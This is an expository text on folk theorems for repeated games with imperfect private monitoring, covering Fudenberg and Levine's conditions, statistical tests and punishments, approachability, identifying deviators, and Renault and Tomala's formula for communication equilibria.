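In Lehrer's two-player games, the player who detects a deviation can also punish it. With more players, those who notice may be too few to punish effectively, and the rest may have seen nothing unusual. Those who noticed then have to inform the others through their actions, and the deviator may try to stop them. Fudenberg and Levine proved a folk theorem for such games in *An Approximate Folk Theorem with Imperfect Private Information* (1991, reprinted in 2008; earlier version circulated as an MIT working paper in 1989).

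Fudenberg and Levine proved that players in an informationally connected game can sustain every payoff that is both enforceable and mutually punishable. Enforceability means that some player can detect any profitable deviation. Connectedness lets that player inform everyone else, and mutual punishability lets them punish the deviation without knowing who deviated.

A four-player version of the running example illustrates these conditions. The players sit in a circle, numbered 1 to 4. At each stage, each player chooses a single action, cooperate or defect, against all three others. Her payoff is the average of her prisoner's dilemma payoffs against them, so everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. Each player receives a good or bad signal about each of her two neighbours, with the usual 10% error rate, but no signal about the player opposite.

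### Informational connectedness

Suppose player i wants to warn player j, and player k may try to interfere. The players agree on a profile x of mixed actions for when there is no news, and on a different action $\hat x^i$ for player i when there is. Player i has a direct link to player j despite player k if they can choose these actions so that

$$P^j(\cdot\mid \hat x^i,y^k,x^{-ik})\ne P^j(\cdot\mid x)\quad\text{for every mixed action } y^k.$$

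Here $P^j$ gives the probabilities of player j's signals, and $x^{-ik}$ lists the agreed actions of everyone except i and k. Whatever player k does, the distribution of player j's signals after a warning differs from the one he expects when there is no news. The game is informationally connected if, for any i, j and k, a chain of such links leads from i to j without passing through k. With two players there is no third player to interfere, so the condition always holds.

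The circle is informationally connected. Player 1 can warn each neighbour by defecting, since nobody else's action affects their signals about her. She can get a message to player 3, who sits opposite, through player 2 or player 4, and no single player can block both routes. If three players sat in a line and saw signals only about their neighbours, the player in the middle could block all information passing between the other two.

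The condition prevents player k from blocking a warning, but he may still be able to fake one. In the earlier voting game, the players learn only which option had the majority. Suppose they agree that when there is no news, player 2 votes A and the other two vote B, so the majority is B. Player 1 warns player 2 by voting A, which makes A the majority however player 3 votes. Player 3 can cause the same result by voting A when there is no news. But a false warning gains him little if it leads the players to punish everyone, including him.

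### Enforceable payoffs

A payoff vector is enforceable if some profile of mixed actions yields it and every deviation that would earn a player more changes the signal probabilities of at least one other player. In the circle, (3, 3, 3, 3) is enforceable because a player who defects makes bad signals more likely for both neighbours. It would not be enforceable if the other players' signals did not depend on player 1's action.

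This condition is stricter than Lehrer's in one respect, because it does not count information that the deviator loses. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which player 2 must cooperate to see player 1's action, while player 1 sees nothing. Now give player 2 a third action, a wave, which player 1 can see and which gives payoffs (1, 0). Player 2 can now report his signals by waving or not waving. By Lehrer's theorem, the players can sustain (3, 3), because if player 2 defects, he no longer knows what to report. But (3, 3) is not enforceable, because his defection does not change player 1's signals.

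Enforceability is also a condition on a single stage. In the game of calling and playing numbers, two players reach (1.5, 1.5) by using earlier signals to coordinate. No profile of independent actions in one stage gives them this payoff without leaving one of them a profitable deviation that the other cannot see. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem covers more players than Lehrer's, but it therefore misses some of the payoffs he found for two players.

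### Mutually punishable payoffs

A payoff vector v is mutually punishable if there is one profile z of mixed actions such that

$$\max_{a^i}\ g^i(a^i,z^{-i})\le v^i\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

If everyone else follows z, no player can get more than her component of v. In the circle, all four players hold one another to 1 at the same time by defecting. More generally, a payoff vector is mutually punishable if it gives every player at least as much as some equilibrium of the stage game, because the players can use that equilibrium as the punishment.

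With two players, this requirement excludes no individually rational payoff. Let $z^2$ be a mixed action of player 2 that holds player 1 to her minmax level $v^1$, and let $z^1$ be a mixed action of player 1 that holds player 2 to his minmax level $v^2$. If they play $(z^1, z^2)$, neither player can get more than their minmax level by deviating, so this one profile punishes both as severely as possible.

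This argument fails with three players, because player 1 may need one action to help punish player 2 and a different one to help punish player 3. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each do a job for player 1, which lowers the worker's payoff by 0.6 and raises player 1's by 1. Each player also has to shun one of the other two. Apart from the jobs, a player gets 0 if both others shun her and 1 otherwise. If players 2 and 3 always work and each player shuns a different person, the payoffs are (3, 0.4, 0.4). They sum to 3.8, compared with 3 if nobody works.

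Any two players can hold the third to 0 by shunning her, so (3, 0.4, 0.4) is individually rational. But player 1 can shun only one of the two workers at each stage, so the probability that both others shun player 2 and the probability that both others shun player 3 add up to at most 1, however the players randomise. If the workers stop working, their expected payoffs then add up to at least 1, so no profile can hold both to 0.4 at once.

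The theorem does not cover this efficient payoff, even if player 1 can see exactly who has stopped working and the players could punish that person alone. Deb and colleagues write that Fudenberg and Levine "abstract away from the identification problem". The theorem does not settle whether the players can sustain such payoffs in some other way.

### A block, phase by phase

According to a 1992 review of *An approximate folk theorem with imperfect private information*, the players in the proof aim for the target payoff, test for statistically important deviations, communicate the results and punish if necessary. For example, a schedule for the circle could combine these phases using blocks of 20 sub-blocks, each 10,100 stages long.

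**Play the target.** All four players cooperate for 10,000 stages.

Each player tests each neighbour by calculating the frequency of bad signals about them. The expected frequency for an honest neighbour is 10%, and a neighbour fails the test if the frequency is above 13%. By Hoeffding's inequality, an honest neighbour fails with probability at most e⁻¹⁸, or about 0.000000015.

The players spread the news of a failed test in two rounds of 50 stages. A player whose test failed defects in both rounds, and everyone else starts by cooperating. A player who gets more than 50% bad signals about either neighbour in the first round learns that something is wrong and defects in the second. Two rounds are enough because a message that avoids one player can reach the other three in at most two steps. If player 1 deviated and only player 2 noticed, player 3 learns of it in the first round and player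 4 in the second. Player 1 cannot change the signals the other players receive about each other.

Every player who has heard the news punishes everyone by defecting from the next sub-block until the end of the block. Players do not need to know where the news came from.

Play restarts at the beginning of the next block, when everyone goes back to cooperating. The review describes the punishment as lasting for the rest of the game, but if the players join many such blocks together, it lasts only for the rest of the block.

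As in the two-player schedule, player 1 can gain a little by staying just within the tolerance until the last sub-block and then defecting throughout that sub-block. This gives her about 3.09, compared with 3 from cooperating.

Player 1 could also try to leave player 3 uninformed, for example by defecting only in the second round of messages. Players 2 and 4 would then start punishing without player 3. But while they defect and only player 3 cooperates, player 1 gets at most (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Player 3 will notice his neighbours' defections at the next test.

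The punishment also hurts the three innocent players, so a false alarm does more harm than it would if the players could single out a suspect. But if everyone follows the plan, the probability of any false alarm in the block, including those from misread messages, is below 0.0001.

In other games, the players may need a separate stretch of communication for each link and each player who might interfere with it. In each stretch, they play the agreed profile x, and the receiver tests whether his signals fit it. Even if an interfering player adapts to what she sees, her average behaviour amounts to some mixed action $y^k$, and the resulting signal probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from those under x. The receiver therefore detects the warning if the test is long enough. As with Lehrer's reports, the players can make these stretches a negligible part of the block.

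### The theorem under two criteria

Fudenberg and Levine prove that if a game is informationally connected, its equilibrium payoffs include the enforceable, mutually punishable ones. The result holds for two ways of evaluating an endless stream of payoffs.

Under one criterion, each player cares about the lower limit of her average payoffs,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \gamma_T^i(\sigma).$$

A gain of any fixed size does not change this limit, so the strategies can be exact equilibria under this criterion even if players could make small gains near the ends of blocks.

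Under the other criterion, players discount future payoffs by a factor δ, and player i's payoff is

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}\,\mathbb E_\sigma[g^i(a_t)].$$

Small gains near the ends of blocks now count, so Fudenberg and Levine use ε-equilibria and let ε go to zero as δ tends to 1. The blocks must be long enough for reliable tests, but short compared with the time over which payoffs matter to the players. A block in the circle lasts 202,000 stages. If δ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, each block carries at most about 0.2% of the total weight, so its length has little effect on the discounted payoff.

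The two criteria are closely related, because a discounted payoff is a weighted average of the average payoffs over all finite horizons. Renault and Tomala show that the average over the first T stages receives weight $T(1-\delta)^2\delta^{T-1}$, which is largest when T is close to 1/(1 − δ). If a player's average payoffs converge, then as δ tends to 1 her discounted payoff converges to the same limit. If her averages keep rising and falling, the discounted payoff may stay above their lower limit. A deviation that is unprofitable under the first criterion can then be profitable for some very patient players who discount.

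### In what sense are the equilibria sequential?

A Nash equilibrium only requires that players have no reason to deviate from the plan at the beginning. A sequential equilibrium also requires them to respond optimally after every history, including histories that the plan would never produce, given their beliefs about what they have not seen. The difference matters here because a player with bad news has a reason to withhold it.

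Suppose player 2 gets a false alarm in the first test of a block in the circle. If he passes it on, everyone gets 1 instead of 3 for the remaining 19 sub-blocks, which lowers his total payoff by about 384,000 units. He would rather say nothing, and he may suspect that the alarm is false, since his partners were supposed to cooperate. Averaged over a horizon of 100 million stages, however, the loss is less than 0.004 per stage.

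The equilibria are sequential in an approximate sense. Deb and colleagues describe Fudenberg and Levine's uniform sequential equilibrium as essentially requiring that, after any history, no deviation gains more than ε on average over a suitably long future. The bound holds even for a player who knows the complete history, so it does not depend on her beliefs. But punishers may give up a large total payoff, and the condition does not make a threat credible to a player who cares mainly about the current block.

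### Some long horizons, but not all

The remaining weakness is in the words "suitably long". In a uniform equilibrium, the bound on gains holds at every horizon from some T₀ on. Deb and colleagues point out that Fudenberg and Levine's definition instead has the form

$$\forall\,T_0\ \ \exists\,T\ge T_0:\quad \text{no deviation gains more than } \varepsilon \text{ over } T \text{ stages}.$$

So deviating is unprofitable at some arbitrarily long horizons but may be profitable at other arbitrarily long horizons in between. A uniform sequential equilibrium therefore need not be a uniform equilibrium. According to Deb and colleagues, Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge this limitation but say they could not strengthen the result.

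This can happen when blocks grow too fast. Suppose each block in the circle is ten times as long as all earlier play together and still has 20 sub-blocks. If earlier play lasted S stages, each new sub-block lasts S/2. A player who has always cooperated now defects throughout the first sub-block. At the end of that sub-block, her average payoff so far is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/1.5, or about 3.33. By the end of the block, punishment has reduced it to about 1.32. Deviations gain little if the game stops at the end of a late block, but they can gain a third of a unit per stage if it stops after the first sub-block.

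This difference affects the strategies more than the payoffs. The block is a finite game with an ε-Nash equilibrium whose payoff is close to the target, and the players can make ε arbitrarily small by using longer tests and more sub-blocks. The same construction works for any enforceable, mutually punishable payoff in an informationally connected game. By the lemma on joining finite equilibria, the players can combine such blocks into a uniform equilibrium with that payoff.

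This step needs the construction, because the theorem's statement about discounted games would not be enough. Renault and Tomala define a set of payoffs that players can approximate by ε-equilibria of discounted games, for every ε. They knew of no game in which this set is larger than the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs, but they had no proof that the two sets are always equal.

### How often do the players punish?

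Deb and colleagues report that Fudenberg and Levine were also concerned about how often punishments occur when everyone follows the plan. Long-run average payoffs are a poor measure of this, because they are close to the target if the share of time spent on punishment goes to zero, even if the punishments never stop.

For example, suppose the probability of a false alarm in block k is 1/k, independently of the other blocks. The expected number of punishments is about 7.5 in the first 1,000 blocks and 14.4 in the first million. Punishments become rare, but with probability one they never stop. If the probability is 1/k² instead, the expected number over the whole infinite game is about 1.6, so with probability one the punishments eventually stop. With a fixed discount factor and blocks of fixed length, the false alarm probability stays the same from block to block, and the players will keep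 punishing each other even if no one deviates.

Strongly uniform equilibrium, which Deb and colleagues introduced in 2013, deals with both problems. It requires the bound on gains to hold for all sufficiently long horizons after every history. They note that punishments almost surely cease in such an equilibrium.

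## What happens when a deviation is noticed but the deviator is not known?

In Fudenberg and Levine's construction, players punish everyone at once, so they don't need to know who deviated. To sustain payoffs that are not mutually punishable, players must aim the punishment at one deviator, or at least at a small group of suspects. How far they can do this depends on what the signals reveal about who did what.

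### Signals that identify the deviator

Signals are semi-standard if each player's actions fall into classes and everyone learns, after each stage, which class each player's action belonged to. Lehrer solved this case for any number of players in 1990. As Renault and Tomala state the result, the uniform equilibrium payoffs are

$$E_\infty=\operatorname{conv} g(D)\ \cap\ IR.$$

D contains the profiles of independent mixed actions in which no player can gain by replacing an action she uses with another from the same class. Only such replacements go undetected. A player learns the others' classes whatever she does, so all her actions are equally informative, and the others cannot detect a replacement by asking what she saw. The players reach the weighted averages in conv g(D) by alternating between profiles on a fixed schedule.

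IR refers to the ordinary minmax levels, where the punishers randomise independently. Everyone hears the same announcements, so the punishers have no shared secret they could use to correlate their actions without the deviator knowing.

For example, suppose each of three players chooses full effort, half effort or no effort. A player earns three times the average effort of the other two, plus 1 minus her own effort. Everyone gets 3 if all make full effort, 2 if all make half effort and 1 if nobody makes any. The public announcement shows who made no effort but does not distinguish half effort from full effort. Half effort always earns a player 0.5 more than full effort, so no profile in D includes full effort. The players can sustain (2, 2, 2) but not (3, 3, 3).

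Identifying the deviator is easy because each player leaves a separate public record. At the end of a sub-block, the players check whether each of the three players' classes appeared with the agreed frequencies. Player 1 cannot change the frequencies of player 2's classes, so she cannot frame him. If she keeps her own classes at the agreed frequencies, she gains almost nothing by deviating, because the plan already uses her best action within each class. Since the data are public, all players agree on whom to punish for the rest of the block.

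In *Finitely repeated games with semi-standard monitoring*, Contou-Carrère and Tomala (2010) studied pure strategies in games with a known last stage. They assumed that, for each player, the stage game has an equilibrium that gives her more than her minmax level. The equilibrium payoffs then converge to a set of the same form as Lehrer's. The set may be smaller if punishments must be optimal for the punishers. A punisher who can earn more by switching within her class will do so unnoticed, so the punishments must come from D.

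According to Renault and Tomala, semi-standard signals were still the only nontrivial class in 2011 for which the uniform equilibrium payoffs were known for any number of players and all payoff functions.

### Two lies that produce the same reports

Renault and Tomala give a three-player example in which nobody can identify the deviator. Players 1 and 2 can each hold back or grab. Player 3 can stay neutral, pay player 1 or pay player 2, and always earns 0 himself. The payoffs of players 1 and 2 are:

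| | Player 3 stays neutral | Player 3 pays player 1 | Player 3 pays player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither grabs** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Only player 1 grabs** | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Only player 2 grabs** | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Both grab** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

Players 1 and 2 see each other's actions, while player 3 sees nothing. A mediator collects reports from the players and recommends actions to them. Player 3 can hold player 1 to 0 by always paying player 2, and can hold player 2 to 0 by always paying player 1, so all minmax levels are 0. The payoff (0.5, 0.5, 0) is therefore individually rational. It is also feasible, for example if players 1 and 2 both grab at every other stage while player 3 stays neutral.

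Now consider two deviations:

- Player 1 always grabs and always reports that player 2 grabbed.
- Player 2 always grabs and always reports that player 1 grabbed.

If player 1 deviates, player 2 truthfully reports that player 1 grabbed, and player 1 falsely reports that player 2 did. If player 2 deviates, player 1's report is true and player 2's is false. Either way, the mediator hears players 1 and 2 accuse each other at every stage, so player 3 receives the same recommendations with the same probabilities.

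Over T stages, let $\lambda_N$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the expected shares of stages at which player 3 stays neutral, pays player 1 and pays player 2. A player who always grabs earns at least 1 when player 3 is neutral. Player 1's deviation therefore earns her at least $\lambda_N+2\lambda_1$ on average, and player 2's earns him at least $\lambda_N+2\lambda_2$. Together these come to at least

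$$2\lambda_N+2\lambda_1+2\lambda_2=2.$$

In an equilibrium with payoff (x¹, x², 0), neither deviation gains more than ε in a long enough game. Hence x¹ + x² ≥ 2 − 2ε for every ε > 0, which means

$$x^1+x^2\ge 2.$$

If the target payoff is (0.5, 0.5, 0), at least one of the two lies earns 1 or more, whatever the mediator does. The mediator therefore cannot sustain the target, and neither can the players by themselves, since every uniform equilibrium payoff is also a communication equilibrium payoff.

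All feasible payoffs with x¹ + x² ≥ 2 are sustainable with the mediator's help. For example, the players reach (1.5, 1.5, 0) if player 3 stays neutral while players 1 and 2 take turns grabbing. As soon as a report does not match this plan, the mediator starts a permanent punishment in which, at each stage, player 3 rewards player 2 with probability λ and player 1 with probability 1 − λ. Whatever they play, a deviating player 1 then expects 2(1 − λ) per stage and a deviating player 2 expects 2λ, so both expect 1 when λ = 1/2.

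For a general target, the punishment deters both suspects if

$$2(1-\lambda)\le x^1\quad\text{and}\quad 2\lambda\le x^2.$$

Some λ between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions exactly when x¹ + x² ≥ 2. For (0.5, 1.5, 0), λ must be 3/4.

If everyone saw all actions, every feasible payoff in the same game would be an equilibrium payoff, and x¹ + x² could be anything from 0 to 3. With no observation at all, x¹ + x² would have to be exactly 2. Mutual observation therefore lets players 1 and 2 earn more than 2 between them, but it does not allow punishments harsh enough to sustain a total below 2.

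Renault and Tomala also use the game to show how much weaker lower equilibrium is. Suppose player 3 alternates between rewarding only player 2 and rewarding only player 1, in ever longer spells. If each spell is ten times as long as the whole punishment before it, player 1's average payoff during the punishment swings between about 0.17 and 1.83. If the spells grow ever faster, the low points of both suspects' averages approach 0, so a lower equilibrium can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoff. As in the two-player case, such strategies are not a uniform equilibrium.

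### Approachability: punishing whoever deviated

In that example, a fixed lottery is enough to punish both suspects. In other games, the punishers have to adjust to what they observe. They can use approachability, a method David Blackwell developed in 1956 for games with vector payoffs.

Each stage gives a vector whose i-th entry is the payoff that suspect i received if i is the deviator. Only one entry describes what really happened, and the punishers do not know which, so they try to bring the average of these vectors down to the target in every entry.

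Let $m^i$ be the average so far in entry i, and let $e^i=\max(m^i-x^i,0)$ be its excess over the target. The punishers treat these excesses as weights. They choose a mixed action for which the next vector r satisfies

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i e^i r^i\Big]\le\sum_i e^i x^i,$$

whatever the deviator does. Suppose such an action exists for all possible weights. (This is the idea behind joint rationality, the requirement that the players can punish all suspects together.) Then the average approaches the target region.

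To see why, let $d_t$ be the distance after t stages between the average vector and the set of vectors that are at or below the target in every entry. Let y be the point of this set closest to the average m. The new average is (tm + r)/(t + 1), so

$$(t+1)^2d_{t+1}^2\le t^2d_t^2+2t\,(m-y)\cdot(r-y)+|r-y|^2.$$

The difference m − y is the vector of excesses, so the punishers' choice makes the expected value of the middle term zero or negative. The last term is at most some constant C², which depends only on the size of the payoffs. Adding up over T stages gives

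$$\mathbb E[d_T^2]\le\frac{C^2}{T}.$$

The expected distance is therefore at most C/√T for every strategy of the deviator, which is the kind of bound that uniform equilibrium requires.

In the example with payments, suppose the target is (0.5, 1.5) and player 3 pays player 1 at the first stage of the punishment. The average vector is then (2, 0), so only player 1 is above the target. Player 3 pays player 2 at the next three stages, which brings the average exactly to the target. If he keeps following the rule, he pays player 1 about a quarter of the time, as in the lottery with λ = 3/4.

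An example from Renault and Tomala's 2004 paper needs a punishment that adapts. Players 1 and 2 see nothing, and each can be quiet or loud. Player 3, who always earns 0, hears an alarm unless both are quiet. During the punishment, the mediator tells both to be quiet, so the deviator alone decides whether there is an alarm. Player 3 has two responses, and each suspect's payoff, if that suspect is the deviator, is:

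| | Response W | Response E |
|---|---|---|
| **No alarm** | player 1: 0; player 2: 0 | player 1: 1; player 2: 0 |
| **Alarm** | player 1: 0; player 2: 1 | player 1: 0; player 2: 0 |

Suppose the target is 1/4 for each. If player 3 always chooses W with the same probability p, a deviating player 1 can earn 1 − p by staying quiet and a deviating player 2 can earn p by being loud. One of them can therefore get at least 1/2.

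Renault and Tomala outline a better punishment, in which the mediator keeps p close to λ, the frequency of stages without an alarm. Whichever player is the deviator, that player's average is then roughly λ(1 − λ), which cannot exceed 1/4.

Under Blackwell's rule, the mediator sets p equal to player 1's share of the total excess, e¹/(e¹ + e²), so player 3 always chooses W if only player 1 is above 1/4. Whether or not there is an alarm, the expected weighted payoff is then e¹e²/(e¹ + e²), which is at most (e¹ + e²)/4, as the condition requires. After 10,000 stages of punishment, the deviator's expected average exceeds 1/4 by at most about 0.01. Setting p equal to λ so far would not guarantee this, because player 1 could be loud for the first half of the punishment and quiet for the second half, when p is still low, and earn about 0.35 on average.

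The mediator can apply the rule because the alarm and player 3's action determine both entries of the vector. In general, punishers may be unable to work out the payoffs from their signals. According to *On an unified framework for approachability in games with or without signals*, Vianney Perchet completely described the convex sets that a player can approach in that case.

### Tomala's theorems

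*Pure equilibria of repeated games with public observation* (Tomala, 1998) uses approachability to punish deviators when all players see the same public signal. It characterises the payoffs of uniform equilibria in pure strategies in terms of the stage game. Undetectable deviations limit what the players can do on the main path, and these punishments determine how far they can push down the payoffs of a group of suspects.

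If the public signal contains no noise, pure strategies remove the need for statistical tests. Everyone can work out which signal should appear, so a single unexpected signal proves that somebody deviated. All players also have the same list of suspects, the players who could have caused that signal by acting alone. In the earlier voting game, these were players 1 and 2. Honest players never trigger a punishment, so the punishment can last forever without a restart.

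The restriction to pure strategies lets a deviator predict the punishment. In the coin-guessing game, for example, the guesser would win every time against a pure strategy.

Laclau and Tomala (2017), in *Repeated games with public deterministic monitoring*, describe the corresponding payoffs for patient players who discount, use pure strategies and must respond optimally after every public history. Two conditions determine the set:

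- **Admissibility.** The players can reach the payoff with action profiles that leave nobody a deviation that is both profitable and undetectable.
- **Joint rationality.** For any weights on the players, the weighted average of the target payoffs is at least the minmax level of the weighted average payoff.

Laclau and Tomala's strategies consist of cooperation, punishments based on Blackwell's method, and rewards. The rewards matter because these players, unlike those in a uniform equilibrium, will not carry out a punishment that lowers their own payoff even slightly.

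In *Nash equilibria of repeated games with observable payoff vectors*, Tomala (1999) assumed that every player observes all players' payoffs. A profitable deviation changes the deviator's payoff, so all players can detect it, but they may not know who deviated. Suppose three players should earn (1, 1, 3), and either player 1 or player 2 could secretly change this to (2, 2, 0). Player 3 sees that somebody deviated but cannot tell which of them it was. Tomala constructed collective punishments against all potential deviators and characterised the equilibrium payoffs for one class of signals.

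When players randomise or signals are noisy, a single observation no longer proves a deviation, so the players again need blocks and tests. They can test at the end of each sub-block and, after a failed test, use Blackwell's rule against the suspects until the block ends. If L stages remain, the deviator's expected total payoff during the punishment exceeds the target total by at most C√L, where C is a constant. This excess is negligible relative to the length of a long block.

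### A punishment made from past actions

Players can sometimes punish an unknown deviator even when no mutual punishment exists. The voting game is the smallest case of a minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two rooms and those in the less crowded room each receive a euro. Everyone learns only which room had the majority. Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini (2005) proved in *A folk theorem for minority games* that every feasible payoff is a uniform equilibrium payoff. They also constructed an equilibrium in which all players choose the same room at almost all stages, so players rarely receive the euro. The punishments reuse the actions that the players took before the punishment began.

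With three players, that equilibrium looks impossible. If all three are supposed to choose room A, one of them can go to room B and win while the announced majority is still A. The other two players can hold a player to 0 only by being in different rooms. With only two rooms, no profile can hold all three players to 0 at once, so (0, 0, 0) is not mutually punishable.

Now let each player visit room B with probability 1% at every stage, independently and in secret. Over a sub-block of 100,000 stages, room B then has the majority about 30 times. If player 1 always goes to B, this rises to about 1,990 times, because one other visitor is then enough for a majority. The players treat more than 100 such announcements as proof of a deviation. A player who goes to B less than about 4.5% of the time will usually pass this test, but gains little.

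After a failed test, the players don't need to know who deviated. They go through the stages at which B had the majority, and each repeats what she did then. At nearly all of these stages, player 1 was in B with exactly one of the others, so when players 2 and 3 repeat their actions, they are in different rooms and player 1 is in the majority whichever room she chooses.

She can win only at the roughly 10 stages where both of the others had visited B, and she cannot increase the number of these stages. If she always went to B, she wins at no more than about 0.5% of the stages in each pass through the list. If she barely failed the test, the figure is about 10%, but the players can lower it by making the visits rarer and the sub-blocks longer. The players' private memories let them coordinate, which a fixed punishment profile does not.

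### When can an observer name the deviator?

These examples leave open whether the deviator is hard to identify because the signals hide her actions or because the statistical problem itself is hard. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) isolates the statistical problem by considering an outside observer who sees every action. The players are supposed to follow given strategies, which may be random and depend on past play. If they do, the record of play is in a target set with probability greater than 1 − ε, so ε bounds the probability of a false alarm. If the record is outside the target set, the observer has to name one player as the deviator.

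Alon and colleagues prove that with n players, the observer has a rule that works against every deviation by a single player. The probability that the record misses the target set and he blames an innocent player is at most

$$2\sqrt{(n-1)\varepsilon}.$$

With three players and a false alarm probability of one in a million, this is about 0.3%. If honest players reach the target set with probability one, the observer can reduce the probability of blaming an innocent player to zero.

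The proof starts with an observer who knows how each player would deviate. Let $\ell_i$ be the probability of the record if player i deviated, divided by its probability if nobody did. The observer blames the player with the highest ratio. Let $E_j$ be the records for which he blames player j, so that $\ell_i\le\ell_j$ on $E_j$. Write P* and $\mathbb E^*$ for probabilities and expectations when nobody deviates, and $P_i$ for probabilities when player i deviates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

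$$P_i(E_j)^2\le\mathbb E^*\big[\ell_i^2\,\mathbf 1_{E_j}\big]\,P^*(E_j)\le\mathbb E^*\big[\ell_i\ell_j\,\mathbf 1_{E_j}\big]\,P^*(E_j)\le P^*(E_j).$$

The last step holds because the expectation of $\ell_i\ell_j$ over $E_j$ is the probability of $E_j$ when players i and j both deviate, which is at most 1. A record that leads to blaming j is rare when everyone is honest, so it cannot be very common when only i deviates. Summing over the n − 1 innocent players gives the bound without the factor 2. The minmax theorem then gives a randomised rule that works against all deviations at once, and replacing it with a deterministic rule introduces the factor 2.

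The square root is unavoidable. Suppose two players should each choose 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and the target set excludes only the case in which both choose 1. Honest players produce this case with probability 0.01%. Either player can raise that to its square root, 1%, by always choosing 1, and the record is the same whoever did it. Whichever player the observer blames in this case, the observer will blame the wrong player with probability 1% if the other one deviated. A false alarm probability that is low enough for detecting a deviation may therefore be too high for identifying the deviator.

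Some deviators are hard to identify even with a complete record. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns tossing a fair coin to move a marker one step left or right, starting 10 steps to the right of the origin. If both toss honestly, the marker reaches the origin with probability one. If it never does, one of them cheated, but the cheat may have chosen left and right equally often while reacting to the other's moves. Alon and colleagues look at the square of the marker's distance from the origin. An honest move raises this square by 1 on average. A cheat who avoids an obvious bias to the right has to keep the marker fairly close to the origin, so the cheat's moves must lower the square on average.

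This example has an explicit rule, but the general proof does not show how to find one. Knowing that a rule exists can be enough to construct an equilibrium. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) studies payoffs that no finite number of stages can affect. There, the players switch to punishing whomever the rule blames, holding that player's payoff close to the minmax level.

The theorem also applies to semi-standard signals if the observer treats the announced classes as the actions. It does not help with the two lies in Renault and Tomala's example, where the mediator has only the players' reports, which are the same whoever deviates. The theorem also assumes that only one player deviates, and Alon and colleagues do not know whether a similar result holds when several players deviate together.

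## Is there a general formula for the equilibrium payoffs?

The formulas so far each cover a particular kind of game or signal. A formula for all payoff functions and all signals, with any number of players, exists only if the players have a mediator. Renault and Tomala proved this formula in 2004. It also bounds the payoffs that players can achieve without a mediator, and in 2011 it was still the tightest known bound that holds for every game.

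### From a single message to a mediator

Lehrer's general formula for two-player uniform equilibria refers to every finite repetition of the stage game, because players may need many stages to coordinate. In a correlated equilibrium of the repeated game, an outside device helps them coordinate by sending each player one private message before the first stage and none after that.

In *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions* (1992), Lehrer showed that a formula for a single stage is then enough. He assumed deterministic signals and that each player can learn something about the other's actions. As Hillas and Liu state the theorem, the correlated equilibrium payoffs are

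$$g(Q^1\cap Q^2)\ \cap\ IR,$$

where $Q^i$ contains the joint frequencies of action pairs that leave player i no profitable safe replacement. These frequencies do not have to come from independent lotteries.

Hillas and Liu extended the theorem to random signals. Their device recommends an action to each player at every ordinary stage of a block, and occasionally tells one player what it recommended to the other. That player can then check whether his signals fit the other's recommended action. Later, each player reports on a randomly chosen stage, as in Lehrer's two-player proof, but the players must repeat their messages because of the noise.

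If a block has 2ⁿ ordinary stages, a player needs n binary digits to name one of them. With the signals of the running example, Hillas and Liu's bound requires 4n/(0.64ε) repetitions of each digit to keep the probability of a misread number below ε. For n = 30 and ε = 1%, that is 18,750 repetitions. Naming one stage for each player then takes 1.125 million stages, which is about 0.1% of the block's 1.07 billion ordinary stages.

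A mediator can do more than this device because it keeps communicating with the players during the game. Mertens, Sorin and Zamir showed in 1994 that this extra communication does not enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs under Lehrer's assumptions. It does help if one player observes nothing, as in the earlier example where only a mediator could sustain (3, 3). With three or more players, the mediator can also pass on a warning from a player who has noticed a deviation.

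### The formula

At each stage, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player. The players act, observe their signals and report them privately. A faithful player follows every recommendation and reports truthfully.

It is enough to study equilibria in which everyone is faithful, because players in any other equilibrium could instead tell the mediator what they saw and let it work out what they would have done next. This argument, the revelation principle, goes back to Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges.

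A player who is not faithful has two choices to make: what to play after each recommendation, and what to report after each recommendation and signal. Renault and Tomala call a rule for both a decision. Let δⁱ be a decision of player i, which may involve lotteries. If the mediator recommends the action profile a and everyone else is faithful, then

- $\psi^i(\delta^i,a)$ gives the probabilities of the reports that the mediator receives,
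- $g^i_{\delta^i}(a)$ is player i's expected payoff, and
- $f(a)$ gives the probabilities of the reports if player i is faithful too.

**Robustness to undetectable deviations.** A decision is undetectable if the reports have their usual probabilities whatever the mediator recommends. The robust distributions over action profiles are those from which no player gains by such a decision:

$$\mathcal P=\{p:\ g^i(p)\ge g^i_{\delta^i}(p)\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \delta^i \text{ with } \psi^i(\delta^i,a)=f(a)\text{ for every } a\}.$$

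This is the earlier condition on safe replacements, extended to any number of players.

**Joint rationality.** Decisions of several players are similar if the mediator cannot tell which of these players is deviating:

$$\psi^i(\delta^i,a)=\psi^j(\delta^j,a)\quad\text{for all players } i,j \text{ in the group and every } a.$$

Now give each player i a weight $q^i\ge 0$, so that the weights add up to 1. Let SD(q) contain all combinations of similar decisions for the players with positive weight. Define

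$$l(q)=\max_{\delta\in SD(q)}\ \min_a\ \sum_i q^i g^i_{\delta^i}(a).$$

The jointly rational payoffs are

$$JR=\Big\{x:\ \sum_i q^i x^i\ge l(q)\ \text{ for all weights } q\Big\}.$$

Renault and Tomala's theorem states that the communication equilibrium payoffs are exactly

$$C=g(\mathcal P)\cap JR.$$

The weights resemble the mediator's beliefs about who is deviating, and l(q) is the lowest payoff, averaged using these weights, to which the mediator can hold the suspects. If all the weight is on one player, l(q) is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when the mediator coordinates their lotteries. With two players, joint rationality adds no restriction beyond individual rationality, and neither does mutual punishability.

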